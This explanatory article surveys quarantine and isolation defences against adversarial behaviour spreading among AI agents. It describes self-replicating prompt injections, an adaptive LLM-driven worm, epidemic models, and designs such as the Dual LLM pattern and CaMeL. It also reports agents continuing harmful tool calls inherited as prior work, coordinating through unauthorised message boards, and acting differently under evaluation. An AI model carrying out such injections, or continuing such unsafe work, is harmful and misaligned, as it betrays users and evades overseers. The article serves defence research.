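# Quarantine and isolation as defences against spreading adversarial behaviour among AI agents

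## What spreads between agents, and what quarantine is supposed to do

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, with instructions, a memory and tools, so that it can take actions such as reading email, editing files, running code or sending messages. Several agents that exchange messages or share files while they work form a multi-agent system. Developers build these systems to split up large jobs. On a software project, for instance, several agents may take tasks from a shared list and message each other about the results.

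An attacker who controls one agent can also use its messages to corrupt others, which then pass the harmful text on. Security researchers describe this process with terms borrowed from infectious disease. An attack agent is one that the attacker controls or has corrupted directly. An infected agent was sound at first and picked up the harmful behaviour from another agent. Quarantine means cutting off a particular agent that is known or suspected to be compromised until it has been cleaned, replaced or cleared.

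Testing every agent before it is deployed does not remove the danger. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) call the security of multi-agent systems "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. If they are right, some of the defence has to act on the system while it runs, and quarantine is an obvious candidate.

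### The parts of an agent, and the way in through each

Five parts of an agent matter here. The model is the trained network that produces the text. The instructions are the developer's standing orders (the system prompt) and the user's requests. Memory holds what the agent has kept from earlier steps or sessions. Tools are programs the agent can call, such as a web search, a database or a code runner. Message channels connect the agent to other agents, either directly or through shared files and message boards.

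An agent's inputs are mostly text, and its model reads them all as one sequence. Prompt injection exploits this by planting instructions in material that the agent should only process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's AI assistant that scores job applications. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the assistant to approve it, and the assistant may obey. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that it will later read.

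Older software had a similar weakness, which programmers have largely fixed. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a poorly written program executes it. Programmers can prevent this by passing the input separately from the query (a parameterised query), so the database engine never treats it as a command. David C argues that language models have no such separation. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and developers can only make it more likely to follow the right instructions by training it or marking up its input. He thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advises designers to limit what a system could do if an attack succeeds.

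Besides using prompt injection, an intruder may tamper with the model before the agent is deployed. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats from a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists models, code libraries and tools as components that can arrive already compromised. A model might contain a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a secret cue triggers it. Wiping the agent's conversation does not remove the backdoor, because the backdoor is in the model's weights.

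Anyone with permission to instruct an agent can give it a harmful instruction. In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe an agent that installs software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, and no software malfunctions.

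Memory adds a delay between an attack and its effects. In an OWASP scenario, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until the agent's memory lists chartered flights as free. If agents share a memory, one false entry about refunds can mislead every agent that looks it up.

Tools bring in outside text, which can include instructions. A tool's description can also mislead, and attackers can publish hostile tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) matches several of these routes to real incidents. For memory, it cites an attack on Google's Gemini model, and for the supply of tools, an exploit of the connector that links agents to the code-hosting site GitHub.

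An attack on one agent spreads to others through the message channels between them. Attackers can forge or alter messages, but they may not need to. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes the group chat in AutoGen, a framework for building agents, where all participants work from a shared message history. An instruction planted in that history reaches each agent that processes it, and agents that refer back to earlier messages pass it on again.

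### Text that copies itself: the Prompt Infection study

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) built a prompt injection that includes instructions for copying itself. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) credits them with the first demonstration of prompts that replicate across interconnected agents. An earlier experiment from the same year, Morris-II, had used a similar method to spread from one user's email assistant to another's. That experiment ran in a closed test system on 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees, so *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly treats it as proof of feasibility, not as a case of a worm spreading through public email.

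Lee and Tiwari's attack text instructs an agent to drop its existing task, carry out a harmful job (the payload) that depends on its role and tools, and repeat the whole text to the next agent. The text also includes a note to which each agent can add data. Their data-theft case involves three agents, none of which could do the theft alone. An agent that reads web pages picks up the text and passes it to an agent with access to a database, which adds private records to the note. A coding agent then writes the program that sends the records to the attacker.

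The experimenters first ran the attack on chains of agents. A reader agent opened an email, PDF or web page containing the text, and agents with roles such as strategist, summariser, editor and writer worked on its output in turn. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. For comparison, the experimenters also tested an injection that could pass an instruction to the next agent but did not copy itself. When each agent saw only part of its predecessors' messages, the non-copying version struggled to compromise more than two agents. The copying version got further, though its success rate was about 20% lower than in chains where every agent saw the full history. The rate dropped because, with limited messages, one agent that failed to pass the text on broke the chain, which is what a quarantine tries to do deliberately.

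In longer chains with a shared history, the non-copying attack was better at data theft than the copying attack, by 8.48% on average, probably because the copying attack required agents to reproduce the text while cooperating on a complicated job.

To see how the text would spread without a fixed order of agents, Lee and Tiwari simulated towns of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. They overwrote one agent's instructions to make it the attack agent at the start. The attack had infected every agent by turn 4.7 in the town of ten and by turn 6.3 in the town of twenty. For the larger towns, they give the time as 23.3%, 24.2% and 21.4%. If these are percentages of the number of agents, as they are for the smaller towns, the times are roughly 7, 10 and 11 turns, and the town of fifty took a little more than twice as long to infect as the town of ten. The number of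 infected agents grew almost exponentially at first, then levelled off as fewer uninfected agents remained.

The spread depended on how the agents retrieved memories. Each agent recalled only three at a time, chosen by recency, relevance and importance, with a language model rating importance from 1 to 10. GPT-4o rated the attack text 1.94 on average, but 10.00 after Lee and Tiwari added a line addressed to the rating model. The text then spread throughout the towns, whereas the version without that line died out after about three turns. The reported speeds therefore apply to an attack tuned to this particular memory system, and they could have been very different if the agents' memories had been ranked another way.

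The attack succeeded more often overall on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4o was better at recognising it. When the self-replicating attack failed, GPT-4o had ignored the text in 66% of cases, against 9% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 often failed by accident, garbling the copy or making some other error, whereas GPT-4o carried out the instructions accurately when it did not ignore them.

Lee and Tiwari proposed a defence called LLM Tagging, which puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the receiving agent can tell it from a user's request. Used alone, tagging lowered the attack success rate (the share of trials in which the attacker got the intended behaviour) by only 5%. This is not very surprising, because knowing that a message came from another agent does not tell the receiving agent whether to follow it.

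Labels did much better in combination with other methods:

| Defence added to the label | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Marking (a special symbol separates user text from agent text) | 0% |
| Instruction defence (the agent has orders never to modify the user's instructions) | 3% |
| Sandwich (the user's instructions surround the earlier agents' replies) | 16% |

The zero may not hold against other attacks. Marking without the label also stopped every attack at first, but 76% got through once Lee and Tiwari altered the attack text to obscure the symbol. They wrote their attacks by hand, and they acknowledge that automatically generated ones can get past defences of this type.

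The study is now dated, and later work has tested newer models. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The basic problem remains. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* tried 14 routes of attack on a system of six agents, and four changes to the system's architecture cut the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. A few per cent may still be enough for an attack that copies itself to start spreading.

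### Isolation is not quarantine

A label leaves every channel open and relies on the receiving agent to resist. Isolation and quarantine close channels instead. Designers set up isolation before they suspect any agent, while quarantine is a response to suspicion about a particular one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend isolation when they advise separating high-risk agents into distinct domains. Isolation needs no detector, but it also restricts uncompromised agents all the time, including from cooperation that may be the system's purpose.

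Other fields use the words differently. For HHS, the US health department, isolation separates people who are sick, while quarantine restricts people who were exposed to a contagious disease and may have caught it. In those terms, cutting off an agent with a confirmed infection would be isolation. Writers on agents also disagree with one another. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, uses "isolate" for cutting off an agent after it starts to behave abnormally. Microsoft uses "quarantine" for a control in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, that blocks an agent while administrators investigate it, sometimes for something as minor as missing compliance paperwork. Elsewhere, Microsoft uses the same word for software components that customers hold back until they pass a series of checks, even though nobody suspects a problem with them. It therefore helps to check what each system does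 before comparing results.

### The five steps of a quarantine

To quarantine a suspect agent, defenders have to detect it, decide what to do about it, cut it off, clean or replace it, and readmit it to the system. What spreads between agents may be a paragraph of plain English. In ordinary computer security it is usually a program, and defenders can often recognise the program or repair the fault that let it in.

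Operators can detect a compromised agent only if it does something observable that sound agents do not, and only if somebody records it. David C advises operators to establish what normal work looks like and to log enough to notice departures from it, possibly including the model's full input and output and its use of tools. He is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. The wording can also change without an attacker's help. Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish attacks in which a system's shared memory copies a text word for word from cases in which one agent persuades another to adopt a goal. A persuaded agent can persuade the next one in its own words, so there may be no fixed string to search for.

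Monitoring behaviour instead of wording has a different problem, which is that harmful requests can look like ordinary work. "Send me the customer file" is a normal message in many offices. An intruder who acts through a trusted agent's account also leaves logs that look legitimate. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that agents can even hide coordination in exchanges that look harmless to an observer who sees every message. Their claim is about what is possible, and most attacks may not be so well hidden. Still, a log with no signs of an attack is weak evidence that an agent has not been compromised.

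The next step is to decide which agents to quarantine. This requires a judge that the attacker hasn't compromised and a threshold set by weighing the harm of removing sound agents against the harm of missing infected ones. Suppose one agent in a hundred is infected, and a detector catches every infected agent but also flags 5% of sound ones. A system that quarantines every flagged agent would remove about five sound ones (false positives) for each infected one. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of false positives but let more infected agents keep operating.

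A language model used as the judge can itself be manipulated, because it has to read the suspect text. In a small example from Lee and Tiwari's memory experiment, a sentence inside a passage dictated the score that the rating model gave it. Human judges are not vulnerable in the same way, but they are slow. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents can outpace human monitoring, and OWASP lists deliberately overloading human reviewers as a separate threat. AWS recommends combining automatic controls, which cut off an agent when its behaviour crosses a set threshold, with manual controls that let staff quarantine or restore agents.

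The cut-off has to cover everything the agent can reach and come before the agent has infected many others. In epidemiological terms, it has to bring the reproduction number, the average number of agents that each infected agent goes on to infect, below one. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* defines an agent's reachable surface as the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. That is a fair checklist for a quarantine. Blocking an agent's direct messages achieves little if it can still write to a folder that other agents read. Some agents can also start sub-agents, which may keep working after the agent is cut off. AWS therefore has operators revoke the agent's credentials, after first capturing its state so that investigators can still examine it.

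Even cutting an agent off completely blocks only future messages. Messages it has already sent remain in other agents' memories and in any shared history. If an uncompromised agent has rephrased one of them in a report, the harmful content now circulates under that agent's name, and closing the original sender's channels does not stop it from spreading.

Remediation is the next step, in which operators remove, replace or reset the compromised agent, or correct its messages. They need a clean version to restore and must know which part of the agent went wrong and when. OWASP recommends keeping memory snapshots for rollback, but rolling back to a point after the infection began restores the infection. Starting a fresh conversation doesn't help either if the harmful text is in a file that the agent reads again after every reset.

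*PropGuard* (2026) traces contamination to the agent where it entered, then uses a separate remediation agent to clean the affected part of that agent's state, such as its memory or a tool's output. The remediation agent writes a new answer to the original task, and the system replays the later steps from there. It can use the other agents' answers only for reference, because they may be contaminated too. Unlike simple removal, this approach deals with messages that have already gone out, but it depends on having found the true source.

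Readmitting a quarantined agent requires a test that a compromised agent would fail. Microsoft's procedure for software components, which trusts a component only after it has passed every check, is a reasonable model in principle, but a component stays the same between checks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners note that an agent can respond differently to identical prompts and that agents may change their behaviour during evaluation. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence about an agent than about a software component.

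Operators also have to close the route by which the agent was compromised, or another agent that is still compromised will reinfect it. After a conventional break-in, this often means installing a patch. When one agent has persuaded another to behave adversarially, there may be no flaw to patch, and a replacement that runs the same model with the same instructions is as easy to persuade as the original. The operators would have to change the replacement's instructions, its permissions or the agents it communicates with.

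## How fast quarantine must act: computer worms and epidemic models of agents

A quarantine brings the reproduction number below one only if it comes soon enough. Researchers studied this timing problem for computer worms long before language-model agents existed. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without anybody opening a file.

*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated the containment of a worm modelled on Code Red. The second version of Code Red appeared on 19 July 2001 and infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Most owners took sixteen days to fix the flaw, and thousands had not fixed it after six weeks. Repairs that slow could not stop an outbreak, so Moore and colleagues asked how quickly and widely defenders would have to block the worm's traffic instead.

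### Blocking the machine or blocking the message

In the simulation, each infected machine tried ten random Internet addresses a second. Of about 4.3 billion possible addresses, 360,000 belonged to vulnerable machines, which the worm infected on first contact. An infected machine therefore took about 20 minutes on average to infect another. The number of infected machines grew exponentially at first, then more slowly as more of the addresses tried belonged to already infected machines.

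Chance early in an outbreak greatly affected how far the worm spread. After four hours without any defence, it had infected 55% of the vulnerable machines on average, but could reach 80% in an unlucky run. Moore and colleagues therefore ran at least 100 simulations of each setting and judged a defence by the infection level that 95% of outbreaks did not exceed after 24 hours.

They compared two defences, address blocking and content filtering. Address blocking discards all traffic from machines listed as infected, much as a quarantine cuts off a particular agent. Content filtering discards any traffic that contains a pattern identifying the worm (its signature), whichever machine sends it. For both, the reaction time is the time from an infection until every uninfected machine has the new address or signature and acts on it.

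Address blocking kept the worm to 1% of the vulnerable machines if the reaction time was under 20 minutes, while content filtering achieved the same with a reaction time under two hours. Address blocking has to be faster because defenders must block each newly infected machine separately, and do so in time for nearly all of them. Content filtering requires only one reaction, since the signature from the first infection blocks all the others. Address blocking that took longer than 20 minutes would slow the worm but not stop it from eventually reaching every vulnerable machine.

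Faster worms left defenders much less time. Against a worm sending 100 probes a second, ten times the speed of Code Red, they had to start address blocking within 3 minutes or content filtering within 18 minutes to hold the infection to 10%. At 1,000 probes a second, even content filtering had to start within about two minutes.

These figures assume that every machine on the Internet takes part in the defence. Moore and colleagues also ran the simulation on a map of real Internet connections, using content filtering with a two-hour reaction time. The worm infected over 25% of the vulnerable machines when the customer networks in 75% of the Internet's administrative regions filtered it at their borders. When the 40 best-connected Internet providers filtered it instead, it infected less than 5%, because so much traffic between other networks passes through them.

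A fast worm could spread through small gaps in the filtering. Filters at the 100 best-connected providers covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, yet a worm sending 100 probes a second could still infect 18% of the machines, however quickly the filters reacted. By the time the filters were on, so many machines were infected that the worm could keep spreading through the remaining 0.3% of paths. For agents, a forgotten shared folder could be a similar gap.

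Moore and colleagues present their figures as minimum requirements. Their simulation made defence easy because the defenders detected every infection and never blocked an uninfected machine by mistake. With agents, containment still depends on how the reaction time compares with the time an infected agent needs to find its next victim. But the specific figures in minutes do not apply, because agents mostly send messages to known contacts instead of guessing addresses.

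### The reproduction number under quarantine

A short formula describes the race between infection and quarantine when defenders miss some infections. Suppose an infected agent infects b others per round for as long as its messages get through. Defenders detect a share d of the infected agents and cut each one off after D rounds. The rest stay infectious for L rounds, perhaps until the job ends.

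A detected agent infects bD others before the cut-off, and an undetected one infects bL. Weighting the two by how common they are gives the reproduction number:

R = b[dD + (1 − d)L]

If defenders detect every infection, d is 1 and R is bD. R stays below one only if D is shorter than 1/b, the average time an infected agent takes to infect another. For the simulated Code Red, that time was about 20 minutes, the same as the limit Moore and colleagues found for address blocking.

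As an example, suppose b is 0.5, so an infected agent infects one other agent every two rounds, and L is 10. These values are illustrative, not measurements of a real system.

| Quarantine | R |
|---|---|
| Detects 90%, cuts them off after one round | 0.95 |
| Detects 80%, cuts them off after one round | 1.40 |
| Detects 90%, cuts them off after two rounds | 1.40 |
| Detects 80%, cuts them off immediately | 1.00 |
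| Detects 90%, cuts them off after one round, but they go on infecting others at a tenth of the old rate | 1.36 |

With a one-round delay, the quarantine has to catch more than eight in nine infected agents to bring R below one. At 80% detection, even instant quarantine is not enough, because the missed fifth alone produce one new infection for each infected agent. Even at 90% detection, the few missed agents cause more than half of all new infections, because each has ten times as long to spread them. The last row adds a term for leaks and shows how an incomplete cut-off can make an otherwise adequate quarantine fail.

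An outbreak can still be sizeable when R is below one. In a large population, the expected size of an outbreak that starts from one agent is 1/(1 − R), which is 20 agents at an R of 0.95 and about 3.3 at 0.7. When R is above one, the expected number of new infections grows with each generation, by 40% if R is 1.4, although any particular outbreak may still die out by chance.

The formula applies only to the early phase, when nearly every agent that receives the harmful message is still uninfected. It also assumes that:

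- every agent is equally easy to infect and has similar contacts, and b does not change over time;
- the agents that defenders miss are no more infectious than those they catch;
- messages sent before the cut-off infect nobody after it;
- cleaned agents do not catch the infection again.

The assumption about missed agents may well be too optimistic, because an attack that is good at hiding could also be good at persuading. Old messages are also likely to cause delayed infections. Both effects would make the true R higher than the formula gives.

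### When one rate is not enough

Averages across different types of agent can be misleading. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* works through an invented example with two classes of agent. Networked agents can write messages and shared files, while more isolated agents only use tools and read some of the networked agents' output. In the first case below, neither class could sustain an outbreak alone.

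| New infections caused by one infected agent | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Networked to networked | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Networked to isolated | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Isolated to networked | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Isolated to isolated | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Reproduction number of the whole system | 1.092 | 0.381 |

Without controls, the infection can pass from a networked agent to an isolated one and back, and this loop raises the combined reproduction number (the largest eigenvalue of the two-by-two table of infections) above one. A team that tested each class of agent separately would have missed this problem. The controls are isolation of messages, quarantine of imported material, stored state that agents cannot alter, and faster removal. They have to weaken the loop, but they don't have to block every route completely.

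The rate of infection may also change during an outbreak. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) fitted standard epidemic models to the spread of alarm among agents in a simulated evacuation, and found that no single pair of infection and recovery rates fitted both phases. Alarm is not an attack, but the result is a reason to keep measuring the infection rate, b, throughout an outbreak rather than only at the start.

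If cleaned agents can become infected again, frequent cleaning may reduce infection without ending it. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports that a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, had success rates of 40% to 84% in tests, depending on the model. The paper also projects the attack's spread among 40,000 agents, each with five contacts per cycle. If operators cleaned 5% of infected agents per cycle, about 95% of the population would end up infected. If they cleaned half of infected agents per cycle, 37% to 58% would.

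The projected outbreak died out when operators cleaned half the infected agents each cycle and each agent had only one contact per cycle. At the average success rate of 63%, 100 infected agents become 163 after one cycle, and cleaning half of them leaves about 82. With two contacts per cycle, the infection persisted, so in this projection cleaning half the agents worked only when contact was also limited. Nobody has observed an outbreak of that size, and the projection assumes that all agents are alike and mix evenly. Real networks have clusters and hubs, which could slow or speed up an infection.

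### Infections without an attacker

So far an outbreak has needed an attacker to start it. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab (2026) argue that an agent could also start one by accident. Reports of OpenAI agents coordinating through unauthorised message boards prompted the paper. For example, an agent on a legitimate task might decide to obtain restricted answers instead of solving the problem. Other agents that would never have thought of this may continue it once they receive it as work in progress.

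The epidemic model puts each agent session in one of four states. A susceptible session has a clean context. An exposed session has received unsafe material but has not acted on it or passed it on. An infected session acts on the material and can spread it. A recovered session has corrected itself, or operators have quarantined or reset it. The infection is in the session's text and doesn't change the language model's weights, so the same language model can be infected in one session and susceptible in another. Recovery gives no lasting immunity.

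Four quantities determine how sessions move between these states. The seed rate is the chance that a clean session goes wrong by itself on a given decision, which Wu and colleagues call accidental mutation. The contact rate is how often an infected session sends material to others. The adoption probability is the chance that a recipient takes up the unsafe behaviour. The recovery rate is how quickly infected sessions leave that state, through self-correction or quarantine. When all agents are alike, the reproduction number is the contact rate times the adoption probability, divided by the recovery rate.

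This is the earlier formula in a different form. Contact times adoption is b, and one divided by the recovery rate is the average time an agent stays infectious, which was 1.9 rounds in the example with an R of 0.95. The formula does not include the seed rate, so training agents to go wrong less often would reduce the number of outbreaks, but each one could spread as far as before. Even if only one decision in 10,000 goes wrong, independently of the others, 10,000 decisions have a 63% chance of producing at least one seed.

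Wu and colleagues measured adoption in an experiment with 20 scenarios, such as handling a security incident or releasing software. A Qwen model modified to weaken its refusals worked on a harmful request up to the point of calling a harmful tool. The experimenters gave this unfinished history to the agent under test as its own previous work and told it to continue. For comparison, they gave the same agents ordinary tasks and, separately, the harmful request directly. They counted only harmful actions that the agent carried out, using a log it could not change.

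| Model | Harm on ordinary tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after an unsafe history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The Qwen row adds little, since Qwen wrote the unsafe histories and its refusals were already weak. The other three models refused direct requests fairly often but were much more likely to finish something that appeared to be under way. A safety test that uses only direct requests would overestimate how well they resist infection.

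The ordinary-task figures are less certain. Each scenario was run only once, and a result of zero in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The unsafe histories were also synthetic, and agents might respond differently to messages from real colleagues.

A further test used shortened histories. GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in 6 of 22 cases where the history ended with a complete tool call, and in none of 38 where it broke off in the middle of reasoning or text. This suggests that passing on a proposed action is more dangerous than passing on unfinished reasoning or text, and that a quarantine might benefit from removing pending actions before another agent takes over. DeepSeek did no harm with any shortened history, but it also completed none of the tasks safely, because it stalled or ran out of time. An operator could have mistaken this inactivity for recovery and readmitted an agent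 that had not corrected anything.

Wu and colleagues reviewed 14 deployments of public systems for testing agents, looking for unintended channels between runs that are supposed to be independent. Under the default settings of one coding agent, mini-SWE-agent, two separate containers (packaged environments for running software) could exchange data over a shared network. Turning off the receiver's network stopped the exchange. Another system, Harbor, gave each run its own network, and the same kind of connection failed. Operators who think the contact rate is zero may therefore be wrong, and they can check with a simple test that tries to send data from one run to another.

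Wu and colleagues describe the epidemic with a mathematical model that they have not run on a population of agents. They did not show agents finding one of these channels and infecting each other through it, and they did not measure contact rates, recovery rates or a reproduction number.

In an epidemic model, isolation lowers the contact rate, while quarantine shortens the infectious period. If there is no attacker, expelling one bad agent does not end the threat, because any agent that now behaves well could start the next outbreak. Wu and colleagues recommend suspending a suspect agent's outgoing messages, revoking its permission for pending actions, and quarantining or resetting it. They have not tested these measures, and they ask future studies to report false alarms and the time to containment along with any reduction in harm.

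### A worm that works out its own attacks

An agent can also spread by breaking into machines. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm built at the University of Toronto and partner institutions. Unlike Code Red, which carried one fixed method of attack, this worm used a language model to examine each machine and work out an attack for it. It could run the model on the machines it captured, so its operator needed no account with an AI company.

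Guan and colleagues released the worm on a closed test network of 33 machines running Linux, Windows and the software of small connected devices. In 15 runs of seven days each, it gained administrator access to an average of 23.1 machines per run and installed working copies of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. Two runs reached a seventh generation of copies.

Only 44% of the worm's attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. But a failed attempt mattered little, because another copy could try the same machine again with a different plan. Surviving copies could also recapture a machine that defenders had cleaned.

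The network was an easy target because every machine had at least one known weakness and could reach every other, and there was no active defence. Nobody removed infected machines during the runs, so the experiment does not show how well quarantine would have worked. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* reports that good segmentation, which divides a network into parts with limited access to each other, can substantially contain the worm. This is plausible, and Guan and colleagues also recommend segmentation, but they did not test the worm on a segmented network.

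The worm spread more slowly than Code Red. It took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the language model. A real attack might be somewhat slower still, because the experimenters supplied the computing power from a shared pool. The number of infected machines also rose roughly linearly at first, not exponentially, so a constant b would describe that growth poorly.

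Guan and colleagues expect the five days to shrink as models and hardware improve. They also found that a restriction within the worm's reach did not hold, so operators need to enforce a quarantine from somewhere the agent cannot alter.

### When every copy can be different

Moore and colleagues found that, for a worm like Code Red, content filtering gave defenders two hours to react, compared with 20 minutes for address blocking. This relied on every copy of the worm containing the same signature. The researchers also note that some worms change their form as they spread. In the extreme case, each infected machine would need its own signature, and content filtering would give defenders no more time than address blocking.

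Language models make this sort of variation easy. The Toronto worm wrote its attacks for each target, and an agent that persuades another can use new words each time. A scanner in Hermes Agent, a framework similar to OpenClaw, has already failed in this way. Its more than 65 rules blocked the original versions of the attack in *AgentWorm* every time, but missed all three of the researchers' altered versions, which were meant to do much the same thing.

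However, filters can look for more than fixed wording. The researchers behind Morris-II, the email-assistant worm, built a detector that flags an assistant when its output is too similar to its input. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it caught all the spreading messages in their test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary cases. The detector works without a copy of the text in advance, but the text has to stay recognisable from one message to the next. The Toronto worm also left regular traces in network traffic. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave it no way to hide these traces, and they warn that a real attacker could use the same model to do so.

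Without a dependable signature, defenders must find infected agents one by one, which is the situation that R = b[dD + (1 − d)L] describes. The delay D then recurs with every new infection, and any step that waits for a person lengthens it. Moore and colleagues concluded from Code Red that system administrators could not routinely intervene in less than 24 hours. A modern security team may be much faster, and a few hours might be enough against something like the Toronto worm.

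Defenders could have far less time to respond when an attack spreads through conversations between agents. In Lee and Tiwari's simulated town of 50 agents, the attack probably took about 11 turns to reach everyone. If a turn took 30 seconds, a person would have less than six minutes to notice the alert, read the messages and decide which agents to cut off. Automatic quarantine can act within a turn, but only by acting before anyone has checked for false positives. One compromise would be to hold a suspect agent's outgoing messages automatically and let a person decide whether to reset or replace it, since held messages are easy to release if the alarm was false.

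## Isolation set up in advance: the quarantined model and separated agents

Isolation set up in advance does not require identifying suspect agents, so it avoids the false positives of an automatic quarantine. For an agent that reads text from strangers, it can mean separating the reading of that text from the ability to take actions.

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. The "Quarantined LLM" reads untrusted text but has no tools, and the other model uses the tools but never reads that text. Despite its name, the first model is isolated rather than quarantined, because it has no tools from the start.

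### Two models and a controller

Willison wanted an assistant that could read his email and act on it without being vulnerable to prompt injection. In 2023, the best available defence was to ask the user to approve each risky action. He doubted this would work, because people who see many such requests learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

In his design, the privileged model takes requests from the user and decides which tools to use. The quarantined model handles anything an outsider could have written, and designers should expect it to go wrong at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, sits between the two models, runs the tools and stores the outside text.

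Willison traces the request "Summarize my latest email" through the system:

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the latest email and store it under the name VAR1.
3. The controller does so, without showing the email to the privileged model.
4. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1 from the quarantined model.
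5. The controller puts the email's text into that request, and stores the quarantined model's answer as VAR2.
6. The controller reports that the summary is ready. The privileged model tells it to display VAR2, and the user reads the summary.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the user's passwords. The quarantined model may follow it, but it cannot send anything, so the worst it can do is write a bad summary. The privileged model could send the passwords, but it never receives the instruction because it receives only the names VAR1 and VAR2.

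Willison allows one exception. The quarantined model may pass an answer to the privileged model if ordinary software has checked that the answer is on a fixed list of labels, such as "invoice" or "complaint". The label can still be wrong, but a choice among four labels carries only two bits of information, which is far too little to hold an attack text that copies itself.

Willison described his own solution as "pretty bad". An attacker could still use a summary to trick the user into pasting private data into the attacker's website. The design is complicated to build, and a single programming mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. He also warned against feeding one model's output into another, which multi-agent systems do routinely.

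### CaMeL: keeping track of where data came from

Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness of the two-model design in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). For example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the steps correctly, but the quarantined model has to find the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the document will go to the attacker.

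The researchers built a system called CaMeL to prevent this. As Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. To find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder, the program would fetch the email, have the quarantined model extract an address, and send the reminder to that address.

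A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from in tags, which CaMeL calls capabilities. In this example, the tags show that the address came from the email and that an outsider could have written the email. Tags can also list who may read the data. The interpreter checks them against a security policy before each tool call. Here, the policy always allows the program to fetch an email but allows it to send one only to a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user.

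Isolation set up in advance does not depend on recognising an attack. This is its main attraction for Willison, who considers a detector that catches 99% of attacks inadequate because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

CaMeL guarantees two things. Outside text cannot add an action to the program, a property called control-flow integrity, and data goes only where the policy allows. The second guarantee is only as good as the policy, which somebody has to write and maintain. CaMeL's designers acknowledge this burden, and also that users may tire of approving actions, which was Willison's original objection to approval requests.

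The designers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings. According to a summary by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks, with comparable task performance.

CaMeL's utility (its score for completing the tasks) looked worse in a later test. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) first used a selection of existing benchmark cases, but no attack succeeded on them, even without a defence, because the underlying model was recent. On newly generated cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but CaMeL's utility was only 27.5%. PromptArmor, which filters out injected instructions, let 7.5% of attacks through and had a utility of 90%.

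These percentages would fit a set of 40 cases in which CaMeL let through one attack and PromptArmor let through three. That difference is too small to rank the two on security, but their difference in utility is large. PromptArmor's filter may do worse against an attacker who has studied it, whereas CaMeL's control-flow guarantee does not depend on how the attacker words the text.

### False data in a permitted plan

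CaMeL can stop an agent from following instructions in outside text, but it cannot ensure that the text is true. If an attacker has planted a false price in a travel agent's records, the quarantined model will return that price. Programs can also contain branches, such as "if the invoice is overdue, pay it today". A forged invoice cannot add a payment to a program that has none, but it can trigger this one by causing the quarantined model to return that payment is overdue.

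Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The problem is worse for these agents because the planner cannot see the screen and has to prepare for everything that might appear on it. The average plan had 39.7 branches, compared with 3.7 for AgentDojo tasks, which gave an attacker many more to exploit. False elements on a web page could mislead the model reading the screen and send the agent to a malicious site.

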